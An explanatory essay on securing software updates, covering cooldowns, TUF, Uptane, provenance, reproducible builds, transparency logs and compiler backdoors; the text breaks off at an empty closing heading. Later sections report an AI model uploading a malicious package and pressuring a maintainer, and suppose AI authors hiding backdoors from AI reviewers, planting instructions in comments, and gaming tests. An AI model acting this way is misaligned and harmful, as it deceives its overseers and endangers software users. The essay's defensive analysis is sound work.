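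The exemption matters even more when software has several layers, because the delays add up. Suppose a flaw is in a small component of a library, which is itself part of an application. If the library has to publish a new version before the application can use the repair, and each waits seven days to adopt it, the application gets the repair after 14 days. A company that waits another week to install the new version of the application gets it after 21. For the urgent fix in the example, those 21 days raise the chance of a break-in by 2,100 in a million.

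Some programmers think the urgency is exaggerated. One of Brockmeier's readers argued that most reported flaws do not matter on his own systems, because other defences cover them. Another imagined an attacker whose network of hijacked computers can test only 1% of websites a day for a new flaw. A website that delayed the update by a week would then have a less than 10% chance of a break-in, which he considered acceptable for many people. By the formula, waiting that week is a very bad choice, because 1% a day is 100 times the value of *h* in the urgent example. An AI system that could search more quickly would shorten the safe delay further.

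An attacker could also disguise a malicious release as a security fix so that it skips the wait. Suppose 1 release in 10 carries a security label and attackers put the label on all their malicious releases. With the earlier numbers, the chance that a labelled release is malicious rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Installing an urgent fix at once then carries a risk of 1,000 per million, compared with 400 for waiting one day and 800 for waiting seven. A one-day wait becomes the best of the four choices even for urgent fixes. Unlabelled releases would contain no malicious code, so there would be no reason to delay them.

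How easily an attacker can pass off a malicious release as a security fix depends on who decides what counts as one. If the maintainer's label is enough, anyone who steals the maintainer's account can apply it. One reader proposed accepting the label only if the release has a CVE, an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. Another answered that anyone can issue one. The first reader replied that an attacker would hardly want to draw so much attention to a malicious release. That may be true of an attacker who needs weeks of secrecy, but the people behind the axios attack needed only a few hours.

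According to Nesbitt, Hex, a package manager for the programming language Elixir, lifts the cooldown when a public warning applies to the version a project already has, or when the maintainers have withdrawn that version. An attacker would then need to get a false warning published about the old version, because a label on the new one would not be enough. Cargo, the package manager for the language Rust, is testing a cooldown without a list of exemptions. A programmer who wants a new release early has to name that exact version, and the cooldown still applies to later releases.

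Willison (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, treats the danger of delaying a fix as a reason to follow security warnings closely, not to abandon cooldowns. That is realistic for a programmer with a handful of dependencies. But in Tanaka and colleagues' study, the median project that adopted a cooldown had 187, and few people could read every warning about that many packages on the day it came out.

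An accurate warning about a flaw does not show that the patch is safe. An attacker who already controls a vendor's update channel could wait for somebody to discover a real flaw, then add a backdoor to the patch that fixes it. An owner who installed the patch at once would fix the flaw but also install the backdoor, while waiting would leave the owner exposed to anyone who had read the warning.

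## How does a device check that an update is genuine?

An owner who installs an urgent patch on the day it comes out cannot wait for others to find out whether it is harmful, so the owner relies heavily on the device's own checks. Most modern devices can check that someone with the vendor's key approved an update. It is harder to check that no newer update exists, or to keep the checks reliable after someone has stolen a key.

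### Hashes and signatures

A device first calculates the update's hash, or fingerprint. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a number of 256 binary digits. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. This was already possible with MD5, an older method, when the creators of the Flame malware exploited that weakness to forge a certificate.

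A hash does not show who made a file, and an intruder on the download server could replace both the file and its published hash. The vendor therefore signs the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret. The device checks the signature with the matching public key, which came with the product.

RSA, a widely used signature method, works with remainders. Suppose the public key is the pair 55 and 3, the private key is 27, and version 2.1 of the imaginary document viewer has a hash of 7. "Mod 55" means the remainder after dividing by 55.

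- The vendor signs: 7²⁷ mod 55 = 28
- The device checks: 28³ mod 55 = 7

The device gets 7 from the signature and compares it with the hash it calculated from the file. If someone had altered the file so that its hash was 8, the numbers would not match and the device would reject the file. In this toy example, anyone could work out the private key by splitting 55 into 5 × 11. Real keys use a number of more than 600 digits, which nobody can split with known methods. Real signatures also pad the hash to block certain shortcuts.

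A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed this exact file. That person might not work for the vendor, and the file might be years out of date. It might also be harmful, like SolarWinds' backdoored updates, which had valid signatures.

### What one stolen key allows

In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) examined how Linux distributions, Firefox, Google's programs and others checked their updates. Every updater that relied on signed files accepted a signature from a single key. An attacker who had that key and could answer devices' update requests, for example from a hijacked server, could install any program on those devices.

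In August 2008 an intruder broke into the server that the Linux distribution Fedora used to sign its software. A passphrase protected the signing key, but staff typed the passphrase on the same server, where the intruder could have recorded it. Fedora then sent its users a new key in a package signed with the old one. An intruder with the old key could have sent them a false replacement in the same way.

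At about the same time, an intruder broke into a signing system at Red Hat, another Linux vendor. Special hardware protected the key, and Red Hat believed that nobody had copied it. The intruder still signed several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote login program. Samuel and colleagues treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key, because a device would accept the file in both cases.

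Some updaters trust any key that a recognised certificate authority has vouched for, which gives attackers more organisations to deceive or break into. VeriSign, one such authority, once issued a certificate in Microsoft's name to an attacker posing as a Microsoft employee. Other updaters rely on an encrypted connection to the download server. According to LWN, Justin Cappos, who helped design the system described next, objects that the key for such a connection has to be on the server, so an intruder who takes over the server gets the key too.

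### How The Update Framework divides the work

Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF) to limit the damage from a stolen key. TUF finds, downloads and checks updates, and leaves installation to the product's own updater. Four roles, each with its own keys, sign small files of metadata (information about the updates). Each metadata file has a version number and an expiry date.

The table combines The Update Framework's current specification with the expiry times that Samuel and colleagues recommend. They called the snapshot role "release".

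| Role | What it signs | Where its keys should be | When its file should expire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role, and how many must sign | Offline | After a long time, possibly years |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file that devices may install | Offline | Around the time of the next expected release |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline | Slightly later than the next expected change to the targets files |
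| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the current snapshot file | Online | After a day or two |

The timestamp role confirms which snapshot is current, usually every day. Fetching a key from a safe that often would be inconvenient, so a program signs with a key kept on a networked computer. Because this key is more likely to be stolen than the others, the design gives it little power.

A device starts with a copy of the root file that came with the product. According to the specification, it then makes these checks in order:

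1. **Root.** The device looks for the next root file. It accepts the file only if enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones have signed it, and if its version number is exactly one higher. The device repeats this until it finds no newer root file, then checks that the last one has not expired.
2. **Timestamp.** The device checks the signature against the keys in the root file. It rejects a version number lower than the last one it saw, and it rejects an expired file.
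3. **Snapshot.** The device compares the file with the hash in the timestamp file, then checks the signatures and the expiry date. It also checks that no targets file has disappeared or gone back to a lower version number.
4. **Targets.** The device checks this file's version number, signatures and expiry date, as well as its hash if the snapshot file gives one.
5. **The update itself.** The device downloads no more than the expected number of bytes and compares the hash with the one in the targets file. Only then does the product's updater get the file.

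In the 2010 design, a device read the timestamp file first and started again if the root file had changed. A device that checks the root file first learns about cancelled keys before it relies on them.

A device that has been switched off for years can catch up by working through every root file it missed. Until then, it still trusts the old keys. If someone steals enough of those keys after the vendor has retired them, they can sign a false "next" root file, which only devices that have fallen behind will accept. An owner who blocks all contact with the update server therefore leaves the device trusting keys that the vendor has retired.

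### What an intruder on the server can do

Suppose the vendor of the document viewer uses TUF. On 1 March, just before the vendor publishes version 2.1, an intruder takes over the download server and starts answering devices' requests. The current timestamp file expires on 2 March, the snapshot file on 10 March, the targets file on 30 April and the root file next January. Samuel and colleagues' analysis of stolen keys gives these results:

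| What the intruder controls | How long he can hide version 2.1 | Can he install his own program? |
|---|---|---|
| The server only | Until 2 March | No |
| The server and the timestamp key | Until 10 March | No |
| The server and the timestamp and snapshot keys | Until 30 April | No |
| The server and enough keys for timestamp, snapshot and targets | Until next January | Yes |
| The server and enough root keys | Indefinitely | Yes |

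With the timestamp key, the intruder can sign a new timestamp file every day that points to the old snapshot file. Because the date is fresh, the device still accepts version 2.0 as the newest. He cannot install a program of his own, because its hash would have to be in the targets file, which he cannot sign.

An attacker who also has the snapshot key could, for example, combine metadata files that the vendor never published together, so that a device installs an insecure version of some component. He could also raise the version numbers so far that the vendor's later files look out of date. To recover from inflated version numbers, the vendor replaces the keys through a new root file, and devices then delete the timestamp and snapshot files that contain those numbers.

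In a freeze attack, an attacker hides a new version without the device owner's knowledge. This is the kind of withholding that CISA warned of. An AI system that had taken over a download server but had no offline keys could freeze devices on version 2.0, and an owner who was already refusing updates would be helping it do so. TUF would stop this AI system from sending out malicious programs, so the owner would not have to refuse genuine patches to keep them out.

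The expiry dates limit how long a freeze can go unnoticed, but the device still lacks the missing patch. TUF lets the product's developers choose the response, such as showing a warning or emailing an administrator. The vendor can cancel a stolen key only by issuing a new root file, and an intruder on the server can withhold that file too. If the intruder can also set the device's clock back, expired files will look current.

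Following the specification to the letter leaves a weakness. If a device receives a timestamp file with the same version number as its stored copy, it stops without reporting an error and before checking whether the file has expired. An intruder with no keys could therefore keep sending the same file, even after it expires. A careful programmer would make the device check the expiry date of its stored copy as well.

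Shorter expiry times would expose a freeze sooner, but the vendor would have to sign more often. If the document viewer's vendor forgot to renew its snapshot file by 10 March, every device would report a possible attack. Using a key more often also gives thieves more chances to steal it.

TUF allows an owner to delay an update and still detect a freeze, because TUF first checks which programs are available and the product then controls whether to download them. An owner with a seven-day cooldown could have the device check the metadata every day and hold back only the program. He would know that version 2.1 was out and how long he had been waiting. If he blocked the metadata too, he could not tell whether his own delay or an attacker was keeping an update from the device.

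### Old versions with valid signatures

In a rollback attack, the attacker gives the device an older version with a known flaw. The vendor signed version 2.0, and that signature stays valid after version 2.1 comes out. A device can detect the attack only if it keeps a record of what it has already received. For example, the TUF program tough stores the latest timestamp, snapshot and targets files on disk for this purpose, according to its documentation on Docs.rs. A newly installed device has no such record, so it would accept any older set of files that had not expired.

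An attacker can carry out rollback and freeze attacks without breaking in at the vendor. Many Linux distributions rely on volunteers to run mirrors, which are copies of the main download server, and a dishonest volunteer can keep offering old files. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) proposes checking several mirrors for the current version and accepting the majority result. With five mirrors, the result is right even if an attacker controls two. In the paper's test with mirrors on three continents, reaching agreement took at most 2.2 seconds. The method assumes that the original server has not been compromised, so it would not help against the intruder in the example above.

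Sometimes a vendor has a good reason to go back to an older version of a program, for instance when an update crashes computers. TUF permits this because its version numbers apply to the metadata files, not the programs. The vendor can sign a new targets file that has a higher version number and lists the old program, but nobody can do this without enough of the targets keys.

### Requiring several keys

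TUF lets a vendor require signatures from several people, each with a separate key. If there are *n* keys, *t* of them must sign, and a thief gets each one independently with probability *p*, the chance that he gets enough is the sum of

C(*n*, *k*) × *pᵏ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

for every *k* from *t* to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* keys out of *n*. With *p* = 0.1 and a rule that two of three keys must sign, this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

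Keys can also get lost. The table's last column gives the chance that the vendor can no longer sign anything if each key independently has a 10% chance of being lost.

| Signatures needed | Thief can sign | Thief can sign, with a 5% chance of a shared flaw | Vendor can no longer sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 10% | 14.5% | 10% |
| Two of two | 1% | 6.0% | 19% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 7.7% | 2.8% |
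| Three of five | 0.86% | 5.8% | 0.86% |

Samuel and colleagues recommend requiring several signatures for the root and targets roles, and think that even requiring signatures from both of two keys is worthwhile for a small project. They consider one key enough for the timestamp role and usually for the snapshot role.

The second column depends on the thefts being independent. The third column adds a hypothetical 5% chance that an attacker finds a single flaw that exposes every key, for example in an operating system that all the key holders use. Three of five is still better than one key, but it loses most of its advantage, and adding more key holders could never bring the risk below 5%.

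Such flaws have occurred. Samuel and colleagues mention faulty cryptographic programs that produced weak keys. Thousands of these keys were in active use, and an attacker could often work out the private key quickly. Samuel and colleagues advise vendors to use different types of key, create them with different programs, and keep them on separate computers with different passwords.

A capable AI system would make independence harder to achieve. A human thief might need a new plan for each key holder, but an AI system that had discovered one unknown flaw could use it against all five on the same day. It might not need to steal any keys. If all five people rely on the same build server to show what they are signing, an attacker who alters the build can get five genuine signatures. Requiring more signatures would then help only if some signers checked the program in another way.

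### Uptane and vehicles

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), that run parts ranging from the engine to the window lifters. Halder, Ghosal and Conti (2019), in *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles*, report that Tesla added code signing to its cars after researchers took remote control of a Model S. Uptane adapts TUF for vehicles, and the Uptane Standard covers attackers whose aims range from reading or blocking updates to taking control of the whole vehicle.

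Uptane uses two repositories. The image repository contains signed information about all the available software, and the director repository specifies what each car should install. *ASSURED* (Asokan, Nyman and colleagues, 2018) describes how one ECU, the primary, sends the director the car's identification number and a list of its installed software, with a signed entry from each ECU. The director replies with signed instructions for each ECU. The primary downloads and checks everything, then passes it on to the other ECUs, which check it again. Some ECUs are too limited to run all the checks, so they verify only the director's instructions.

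The director has to respond to each car individually, so its keys will normally be online, while the image repository's keys can stay offline. An ECU that makes the full checks installs a program only if both repositories list it, so an intruder with only the director's keys cannot install his own program on it. An ECU that checks only the director's instructions is more vulnerable, but the intruder would also have to control the primary or the car's internal network, because the primary makes the full checks first.

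The intruder could try a rollback even against an ECU that makes the full checks. He could sign new instructions that have a higher version number but name an old, genuine program. To prevent this, the carmaker can put a release number for each program in the image repository's metadata, and each ECU can refuse any program with a lower release number than its current one. An ECU that never reads that metadata does not get this protection.

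Asokan and colleagues criticise TUF and Uptane for not verifying that a device has installed an update properly. TUF's designers left installation out so that the framework would work with many kinds of product. In Uptane, the list that a car sends to the director gives some indication of whether the last update took effect, but an ECU under an attacker's control could send a false entry. Asokan and colleagues' own design is meant to give the operator proof of installation.

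Shoker, Alves and Esteves-Verissimo (2023) also object, in *ScalOTA*, that nobody has publicly set out Uptane's security model in rigorous mathematical form. The standard defines the roles and threats in words, which is enough to build a system but not to prove it secure. Shoker and colleagues give outline proofs for their own system, which also uses a director and separate image repositories, but they assume that an attacker might take over one of the two servers and never both at once. That assumption is doubtful if both servers run the same software and an AI system finds a flaw in it.

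### Rollback protection in hardware

If a device keeps its record of version numbers on disk, an intruder who already controls the device can delete the record, reinstall an old version with a flaw they know how to exploit, and keep their access even after the owner has tried to update. Some devices therefore build part of the protection into their chips.

Asokan and colleagues describe secure boot, in which each startup program checks the signature on the next one before launching it. Nobody can change the first program in the chain. Some small chips also store the expected hashes in fuses that the manufacturer can set only once. Secure boot on its own does not stop a rollback to an older version, because that version also has a valid signature.

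A manufacturer can also use fuses as a counter to stop a device from starting older software. Suppose version 2.0 of the software has the security number 4 and version 2.1 has 5. After version 2.1 starts successfully, the device blows a fifth fuse, and from then on it refuses to start anything numbered below 5. No software can restore a blown fuse, so the protection survives even if an intruder takes full control of the operating system. The number of fuses limits how many times the manufacturer can raise the counter.

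An owner who withholds an update can install it later, but he may not be able to undo an update that blows a fuse. If an attacker took over the manufacturer's signing system and gave a malicious release the number 5, that release, once installed, would prevent the device from going back to the last clean version. The owner would then depend on the manufacturer for a repaired version numbered 5 or higher.

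### Who uses these systems

TUF has been in use for years. Docker, whose tools package programs so that they run the same way on any server, has used it to sign those packages. Petrov (2026) describes using TUF with a private installation of Sigstore, a set of tools for signing software. In that setup, TUF delivers the files that machines need to check signatures, because copying them to every machine by hand would be inconvenient.

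A project can use TUF without using all of its protections. Morphir's *Tool release metadata*, which sets the rules for an open-source project's downloads, calls for at least two root signatures but only one targets signature. A thief would still need the timestamp and snapshot keys as well as one targets key, but this is less protection than Samuel and colleagues recommended.

It is unclear how many cars use Uptane in 2026. Two 2018 items in The Update Framework's project news mention Uptane's adoption by the Linux Foundation, whose Automotive Grade Linux project makes software for cars, and a commercial update service from Airbiquity. Neither item gives a number of vehicles.

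The best-documented gap is at PyPI. In 2010, when PyPI had about 8,000 packages, Samuel and colleagues built a prototype for it in which developers signed their own work. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) followed with a formal proposal, which Python's developers put on hold in early 2019 until they found funding. At EuroPython (2024), a conference for Python programmers, two TUF developers said PyPI had still not put the proposal into production. In February 2026 its official status was "Accepted" and not yet "Final".

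The proposal would also protect users less than the 2010 prototype. To spare developers extra work, PyPI would sign their packages automatically, with keys on its own servers. Kuppusamy and colleagues assume that no attacker can get those keys. The checks would catch a malicious mirror or someone who altered a file in transit, but an intruder who took over PyPI could sign new programs. A separate proposal, PEP 480, would let developers sign their own packages. Package installers such as pip would also have to start checking the signatures.

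In an online discussion of *PEP 458*, a member of Python's security response team questioned how much TUF would achieve at PyPI. They knew of no attack on PyPI's stored data that TUF would have detected, whereas people uploaded malicious packages through ordinary accounts every day. Claude Mythos 5's package was one of these, and under the proposal PyPI would have signed it like any other. The objection is a good reason to deal with malicious uploads first, but a lack of past break-ins is weak evidence of what a more capable attacker might manage. PyPI has since introduced signed statements about where a package came from, as Sigstore announced. Many of the team member's colleagues had instead settled on a private copy of PyPI containing only packages that somebody had selected.

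## How can anyone tell whether a genuine update is harmless?

A device that performs every check in TUF will still install a harmful update if the vendor's key holders have signed it. They may have signed it without knowing that an intruder had altered the build, or that a colleague or an AI system had hidden something harmful in the source code. To find out whether an update is harmful, somebody has to check how the vendor made it or what it does.

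### Provenance

Provenance is a signed record of which source code and build process produced a piece of software. For version 2.1 of the imaginary document viewer, the record might show that GitHub's build service made the file from a particular state of the vendor's repository. It would also contain the file's hash, so nobody could attach the record to a different file.

Several projects provide parts of this system. in-toto defines a common format for the records and lets a software project specify who may carry out each step. Sigstore lets a build service sign the records without a permanent key. The service proves its identity and receives a certificate valid for only a few minutes. SLSA, a security framework for software producers, defines levels of protection. At Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record. At Build Level 3, the service must also prevent builds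 from influencing one another and keep its signing credentials out of reach of the code it is building.

Provenance is useful against an attacker who steals a maintainer's password and uploads a malicious file from his own computer. He cannot produce a record naming the project's real repository, so an installer that requires one would reject his file. Provenance might also have made the XZ Utils attack easier to detect. If a build service had made the release archives directly from the public repository, the attacker would have had to put the script that activated the backdoor in that repository, where other people could read it.

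### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a collection of JavaScript components for building websites. One of them has more than 12 million downloads a week, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main public site for JavaScript packages. The project's own account, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, describes how the attacker did it without stealing a password or getting anyone to approve malicious code:

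1. In the morning, the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automatic process ran the proposed code to measure its effect on file sizes, although no maintainer had looked at it.
2. The code put malicious files into a cache, a store of components that speeds up later builds. Two minutes after the system saved the cache, the attacker emptied the proposal and closed it.
3. In the evening, a maintainer accepted an unrelated repair from someone else. This started the release process, which loaded the cache and ran the attacker's files.
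4. The attacker's code searched the build machine's memory for a temporary token that identified the process as TanStack's. It used the token to publish packages directly on npm.

The malicious packages stole login credentials from the computers of programmers who installed them, and used those credentials to spread to other projects. The packages also had valid provenance records, which SLSA (2026) found correctly identified GitHub's build service, TanStack's repository and its release process. A customer who checked all three against the expected values would have accepted all 84 versions.

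Kurmi (2026), writing for the security firm StepSecurity, said the packages had Build Level 3 provenance, and news reports repeated this. But SLSA says that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, and that a service that met Level 3 would have stopped the attacker from poisoning the cache. SLSA has a reputation to protect, but its rules do explicitly forbid one build from putting false entries into another's cache. On GitHub, a project can reach Level 3 by using a shared build procedure that its own developers cannot change, but the project's customers then depend on whoever controls that procedure. Level 3 also would not protect against harmful code in the repository itself.

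Both release processes had failed their tests, so TanStack's normal publishing step never ran. An alarm for packages published during a failed run would have caught the attack within minutes, according to SLSA. Instead, an outside researcher reported the packages about half an hour after the first ones appeared. TanStack considers itself lucky that the attacker's code broke the tests, because a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

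Attackers have since done this again. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of another package in August, all with valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) described a further case from September. A missing or unexpected provenance record is therefore a good reason to reject an update, but a valid one is weak evidence that the update is safe.

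### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source, with the same tools and instructions, gets exactly the same file. If the vendor's build server has added something, an independent rebuild will produce a file with a different hash, so people can detect the change without knowing what the added code does or where it is.

A second team compiling Orion from its source code repository on a separate server would have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, because the backdoor was never in the repository and so would have been missing from the team's file. But Orion's source code was not public, so only SolarWinds or someone it trusted with the code could have done this. Rebuilding would also have exposed the TanStack packages, because a separate build service would not have used the poisoned cache.

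A mismatch is informative only if honest builds match. Many do not, usually for mundane reasons. For example, a program may include the time it was compiled or the name of the folder it was built in. In *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, Levsen (2026) lists these as the most common causes. Developers have to remove such differences one by one, and volunteers in the Reproducible Builds project have been doing this for more than a decade.

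The results vary widely between software collections. Levsen gives figures for Debian, which rebuilds the packages it distributes and compares the results. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) gives the figure for Arch Linux. Reproducible Builds summarises a study of Nix, another large software collection, in its June report (2026) and covers a study of 12,180 popular releases on PyPI in its July report (2026).

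| Collection | Identical after rebuilding | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Debian forky, the version in preparation | 97.2% | May 2026 |
| Debian trixie, the stable version | 95.6% | May 2026 |
| Security updates for Debian trixie | 82.7% | May 2026 |
| Nix | Up to 93% | 2024 |
| Arch Linux | 75.8% | 2023 |
| PyPI | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the rebuilding tool | 2026 |

The Debian figures are for computers with 64-bit Intel or AMD processors. Arch's rate may have changed a good deal since 2023. Nix's rate improved over time. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from 2017 to 2023 and found that between 69% and 91% were identical.

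In May 2026 Debian began to enforce reproducibility. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that its software would block new packages from entering the testing section if nobody could reproduce them, and would also block existing packages that are no longer reproducible. Older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now, and Debian (2026) lets developers request exceptions.

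An owner can also use repro-threshold, a demonstration tool that checks each Debian package with independent rebuilders and allows the installation only if enough of them produced the same file. The demonstration uses two rebuilders, so an attacker would have to compromise both as well as Debian's build server. Levsen knew of only five or six rebuilders for Debian, and asked more people to run one so that users would not have to trust him alone.

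Such a rule would also withhold harmless updates. On Levsen's example machine, 60 of 2,268 packages were not reproducible, so the rule would have blocked patches for all 60. The failure rate is highest among security updates, which owners most need quickly. In May, a strict rule would have rejected about one in six security updates for trixie, although these failures came from only 15 source packages. repro-threshold also requires every component that a package depends on to be reproducible. If each component had an independent 97.2% chance of being reproducible, a package with 50 of them would have only about a 24% chance of passing. Real failures tend to cluster, so the true figure is probably higher.

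On PyPI, a strict rule would block most updates, so Dietrich and colleagues built a tool that ignores differences it can show to be harmless. Where the source code matched, it classified 60.2% of the files from one rebuilding tool and 78.9% of those from another as equivalent to the published version. This makes independent checking far more practical, but an attacker would have reason to look for ways to hide code in the differences the tool ignores.

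Rebuilding does not show that the source code is safe. Anyone who rebuilt XZ Utils from its official release archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly, because the script that activated it was in the archive. A rebuilder therefore has to find out whether the released source matches the public repository, and somebody then has to read the code. Li and colleagues, also cited in Reproducible Builds, tried the first step for 2,984 PyPI packages. Version labels led to the right place in the repository's history for 85% of them. For the rest, the researchers compared the contents of files to cut the number of recorded changes to search from more than 10.3 million to under 65,000.

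### Transparency logs

An intruder who has a vendor's signing key could send a malicious release to one victim and the normal release to everyone else. Independent rebuilders would examine the normal release and find nothing wrong. A transparency log, a public record that its operator can add to but not alter, makes such a release harder to hide.

Most logs use a Merkle tree, a way of reducing a long list to one hash. Suppose a log contains four releases with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The operator hashes them in pairs, then hashes the two results together:

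root = H(H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*))

A law office's computer has downloaded the release with hash *c*. The log operator sends it *d* and H(*a*, *b*), from which the computer can calculate the root. If its result matches the root the operator signed, the release is in the log. The proof needs two hashes for a list of four releases and 20 for a list of a million, because each additional hash doubles the number of releases the proof can cover. The computer also stores the last root it received and requests a similar proof that the operator has only added entries since then.

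Suppose the intruder sends the law office a false version 2.1 of the document viewer. If the release is not in the log, the computer rejects it. If the intruder adds it to the log, the vendor can see a release that it did not make. The log does not stop the attack then, and the law office may install the release before anyone reads the entry. But the intruder can no longer count on secrecy, which matters most if they want to use the same key again.

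Hof and Carle (2017), in *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, designed a log of this kind for Debian's package installer and tested it by replaying more than 3,000 real updates. They also found a way around earlier designs. An attacker could log a malicious version 1.2.1, offer it only to the victim, and release a clean version 1.3.0 to everyone right afterwards. Hardly anyone else would install version 1.2.1 or wonder about it. Hof and Carle therefore propose that the archive publish releases at fixed intervals, so that an extra one stands out. Their log also contains the source code, so investigators can examine it.

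A dishonest log operator could show the victim a different tree from the one everyone else sees. Hof and Carle propose recording each root in a second log, run by someone else. The attacker would then need the help of both operators.

Such logs are already widely used for website certificates. Certificate Transparency lets the owner of a website see every certificate issued for it, including any that an impostor obtained. For software, the programming language Go has had a public log since 2019, and its tools normally check the hash of each downloaded component against it. Neither system checks whether an entry is harmless. The TanStack attacker offered the same malicious packages to everyone, so a log would only have recorded packages that were already public.

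### A backdoor in the compiler

Rebuilders usually use the same compiler as the vendor, meaning the program that turns source code into a finished file. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how an attacker could exploit this. A compiler is itself a program, and people normally use the existing version to compile the next one. Thompson's attack has three steps:

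1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. He adds a second rule, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source code, it inserts both rules into the new compiler.
3. He compiles this altered version and then restores the original source code.

Anyone who reads the source code of the compiler or the login program will now find nothing wrong. The backdoor survives in the compiled compiler, which passes it on to each new version. Independent rebuilders who use that compiler will all get the same backdoored login program, and their matching results will look like evidence of safety. Muto and Suzaki, whose work Reproducible Builds summarises, warn more generally that a rebuild can repeat a compromised build without anyone detecting it.

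David A. Wheeler worked out a reply called diverse double-compiling, which he set out most fully in his 2009 doctoral thesis. It uses a second compiler, preferably one with a different history. Let C be the suspect compiler, *s* its source code and T the second compiler, and write X(*s*) for the file that compiler X produces from *s*. The investigator makes three files:

- D = T(*s*)
- E = D(*s*)
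- F = C(*s*)

D is a new copy of the suspect compiler, made without using C. Its bytes will differ from C's, because T translates source code in its own way, but it should do the same job. If C is clean, C and D should therefore produce identical files, F and E, when they compile *s*. If C contains Thompson's two rules, it will insert them into F. E will not have them, so the difference between the two files exposes the backdoor.

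T can have many faults, as long as they do not affect how it compiles *s* in the same way the backdoor in C does. The method also needs reproducible builds, since otherwise a harmless timestamp could make E and F differ. Wheeler showed that the method is practical by applying it to real compilers, including GCC, which compiles much of the software on Linux systems.

An attacker could defeat the test by altering both compilers in a compatible way. That would be a lot of work for a person, but a capable AI system might find it easier, particularly if it controlled the update channels that delivered both compilers. An investigator could make this harder by choosing an old or obscure compiler as T and running it on a computer that had never been connected to a network. The test would still miss a backdoor written openly in *s*, because it checks only whether the compiler matches its source.

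### Reading the changes

A programmer with permission to change the source code can still add something harmful to it. The build will be clean, anyone who rebuilds the software will get the same result, and the log will contain the right entry. To catch this, somebody has to read the change and understand what it does.

The SLSA framework can record whether a second person reviewed a change, and who. Customers could refuse releases without such a record, but it cannot show how carefully the reviewer read the code. Human reviewers have stopped some attacks, including Mythos 5's attempt to pressure an open-source maintainer into accepting malicious code. But human review is slow, and one project may depend on hundreds of components that other people maintain.

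Automated reviewers can look at every release. Kurmi says that StepSecurity's AI Package Analyst detected the TanStack attack. However, StepSecurity sells this tool, and TanStack's account credits one outside researcher in its summary and another in its timeline, so it is not entirely clear who or what noticed the attack first. The attack was fairly easy to recognise. Each package had gained a 2.3-megabyte file of deliberately unreadable code and a new component that ran during installation. Part of the attack code was copied from a published script, including a comment naming its source.

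One success does not show how many malicious releases a tool misses or how often it raises a false alarm. False alarms matter a great deal because malicious releases are rare. Suppose 1 release in 10,000 is malicious and a tool flags 95% of the malicious ones. The table gives the results for a million releases at three invented false-alarm rates.

| Harmless releases that the tool flags | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
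|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a project with 187 components, each updated weekly, would get about two false alarms a week. Somebody would have to investigate each one while the update waited, and after a year might start approving flagged updates without much thought. The tool is still valuable if people take its warnings seriously. An update it has not flagged is about 20 times less likely to be malicious than one nobody has checked.

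That reassurance holds only if the attacker does not know how the reviewer works. An attacker who can obtain the same tool can test malicious code against it privately and publish only a version that passes. If each new variant had an independent 5% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one of 50 variants would escape is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Variants of the same backdoor are not independent, so the attacker might need many more attempts, but an AI system could produce more variants with little effort.

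### When the reviewer resembles the author

A second reviewer helps most if its mistakes differ from the first one's. If two reviewers each miss 5% of malicious changes and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% will get past both. If the second is a copy of the first and catches only one in five of the changes that the first missed, 4% will still get through.

The same problem arises if an AI model writes the code and another copy of that model reviews it. The author may accidentally add a kind of flaw it does not recognise, and the copy will probably miss it too. If the author is hiding something on purpose, it can check whether it would notice the hidden function itself, and keep rewriting the code until it would not.

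A vendor can reduce this risk by using a model from a different developer, though models trained on similar public code may still share some weaknesses. It can also measure the problem by mixing changes with known hidden flaws into the reviewer's normal work and counting how many the reviewer catches. Such a test covers only the kinds of flaw the testers thought of. The reviewer might also recognise the test and do better in it than in normal use, which seems possible given the difficulty AISI and Anthropic had with simulations.

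The author can also try to influence the reviewer, as agents in AISI's tests did with fake accounts and planted instructions. An AI reviewer has to read text that the author controls, including code comments, so an attacker could put instructions to the reviewer in that text.

Customers of closed-source products cannot read the source code, but they may soon be able to review updates without it. A customer could use Mythos Preview's skill at patch diffing to look for harmful code that an update had added. This would be harder than finding the Windows flaws, because Mythos Preview had a description of each flaw, whereas a customer would not know whether there was anything to find. With Orion, a reviewer without the source code would have had to distinguish SUNBURST's disguised traffic from the program's real usage reports.

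### Releasing an update in stages

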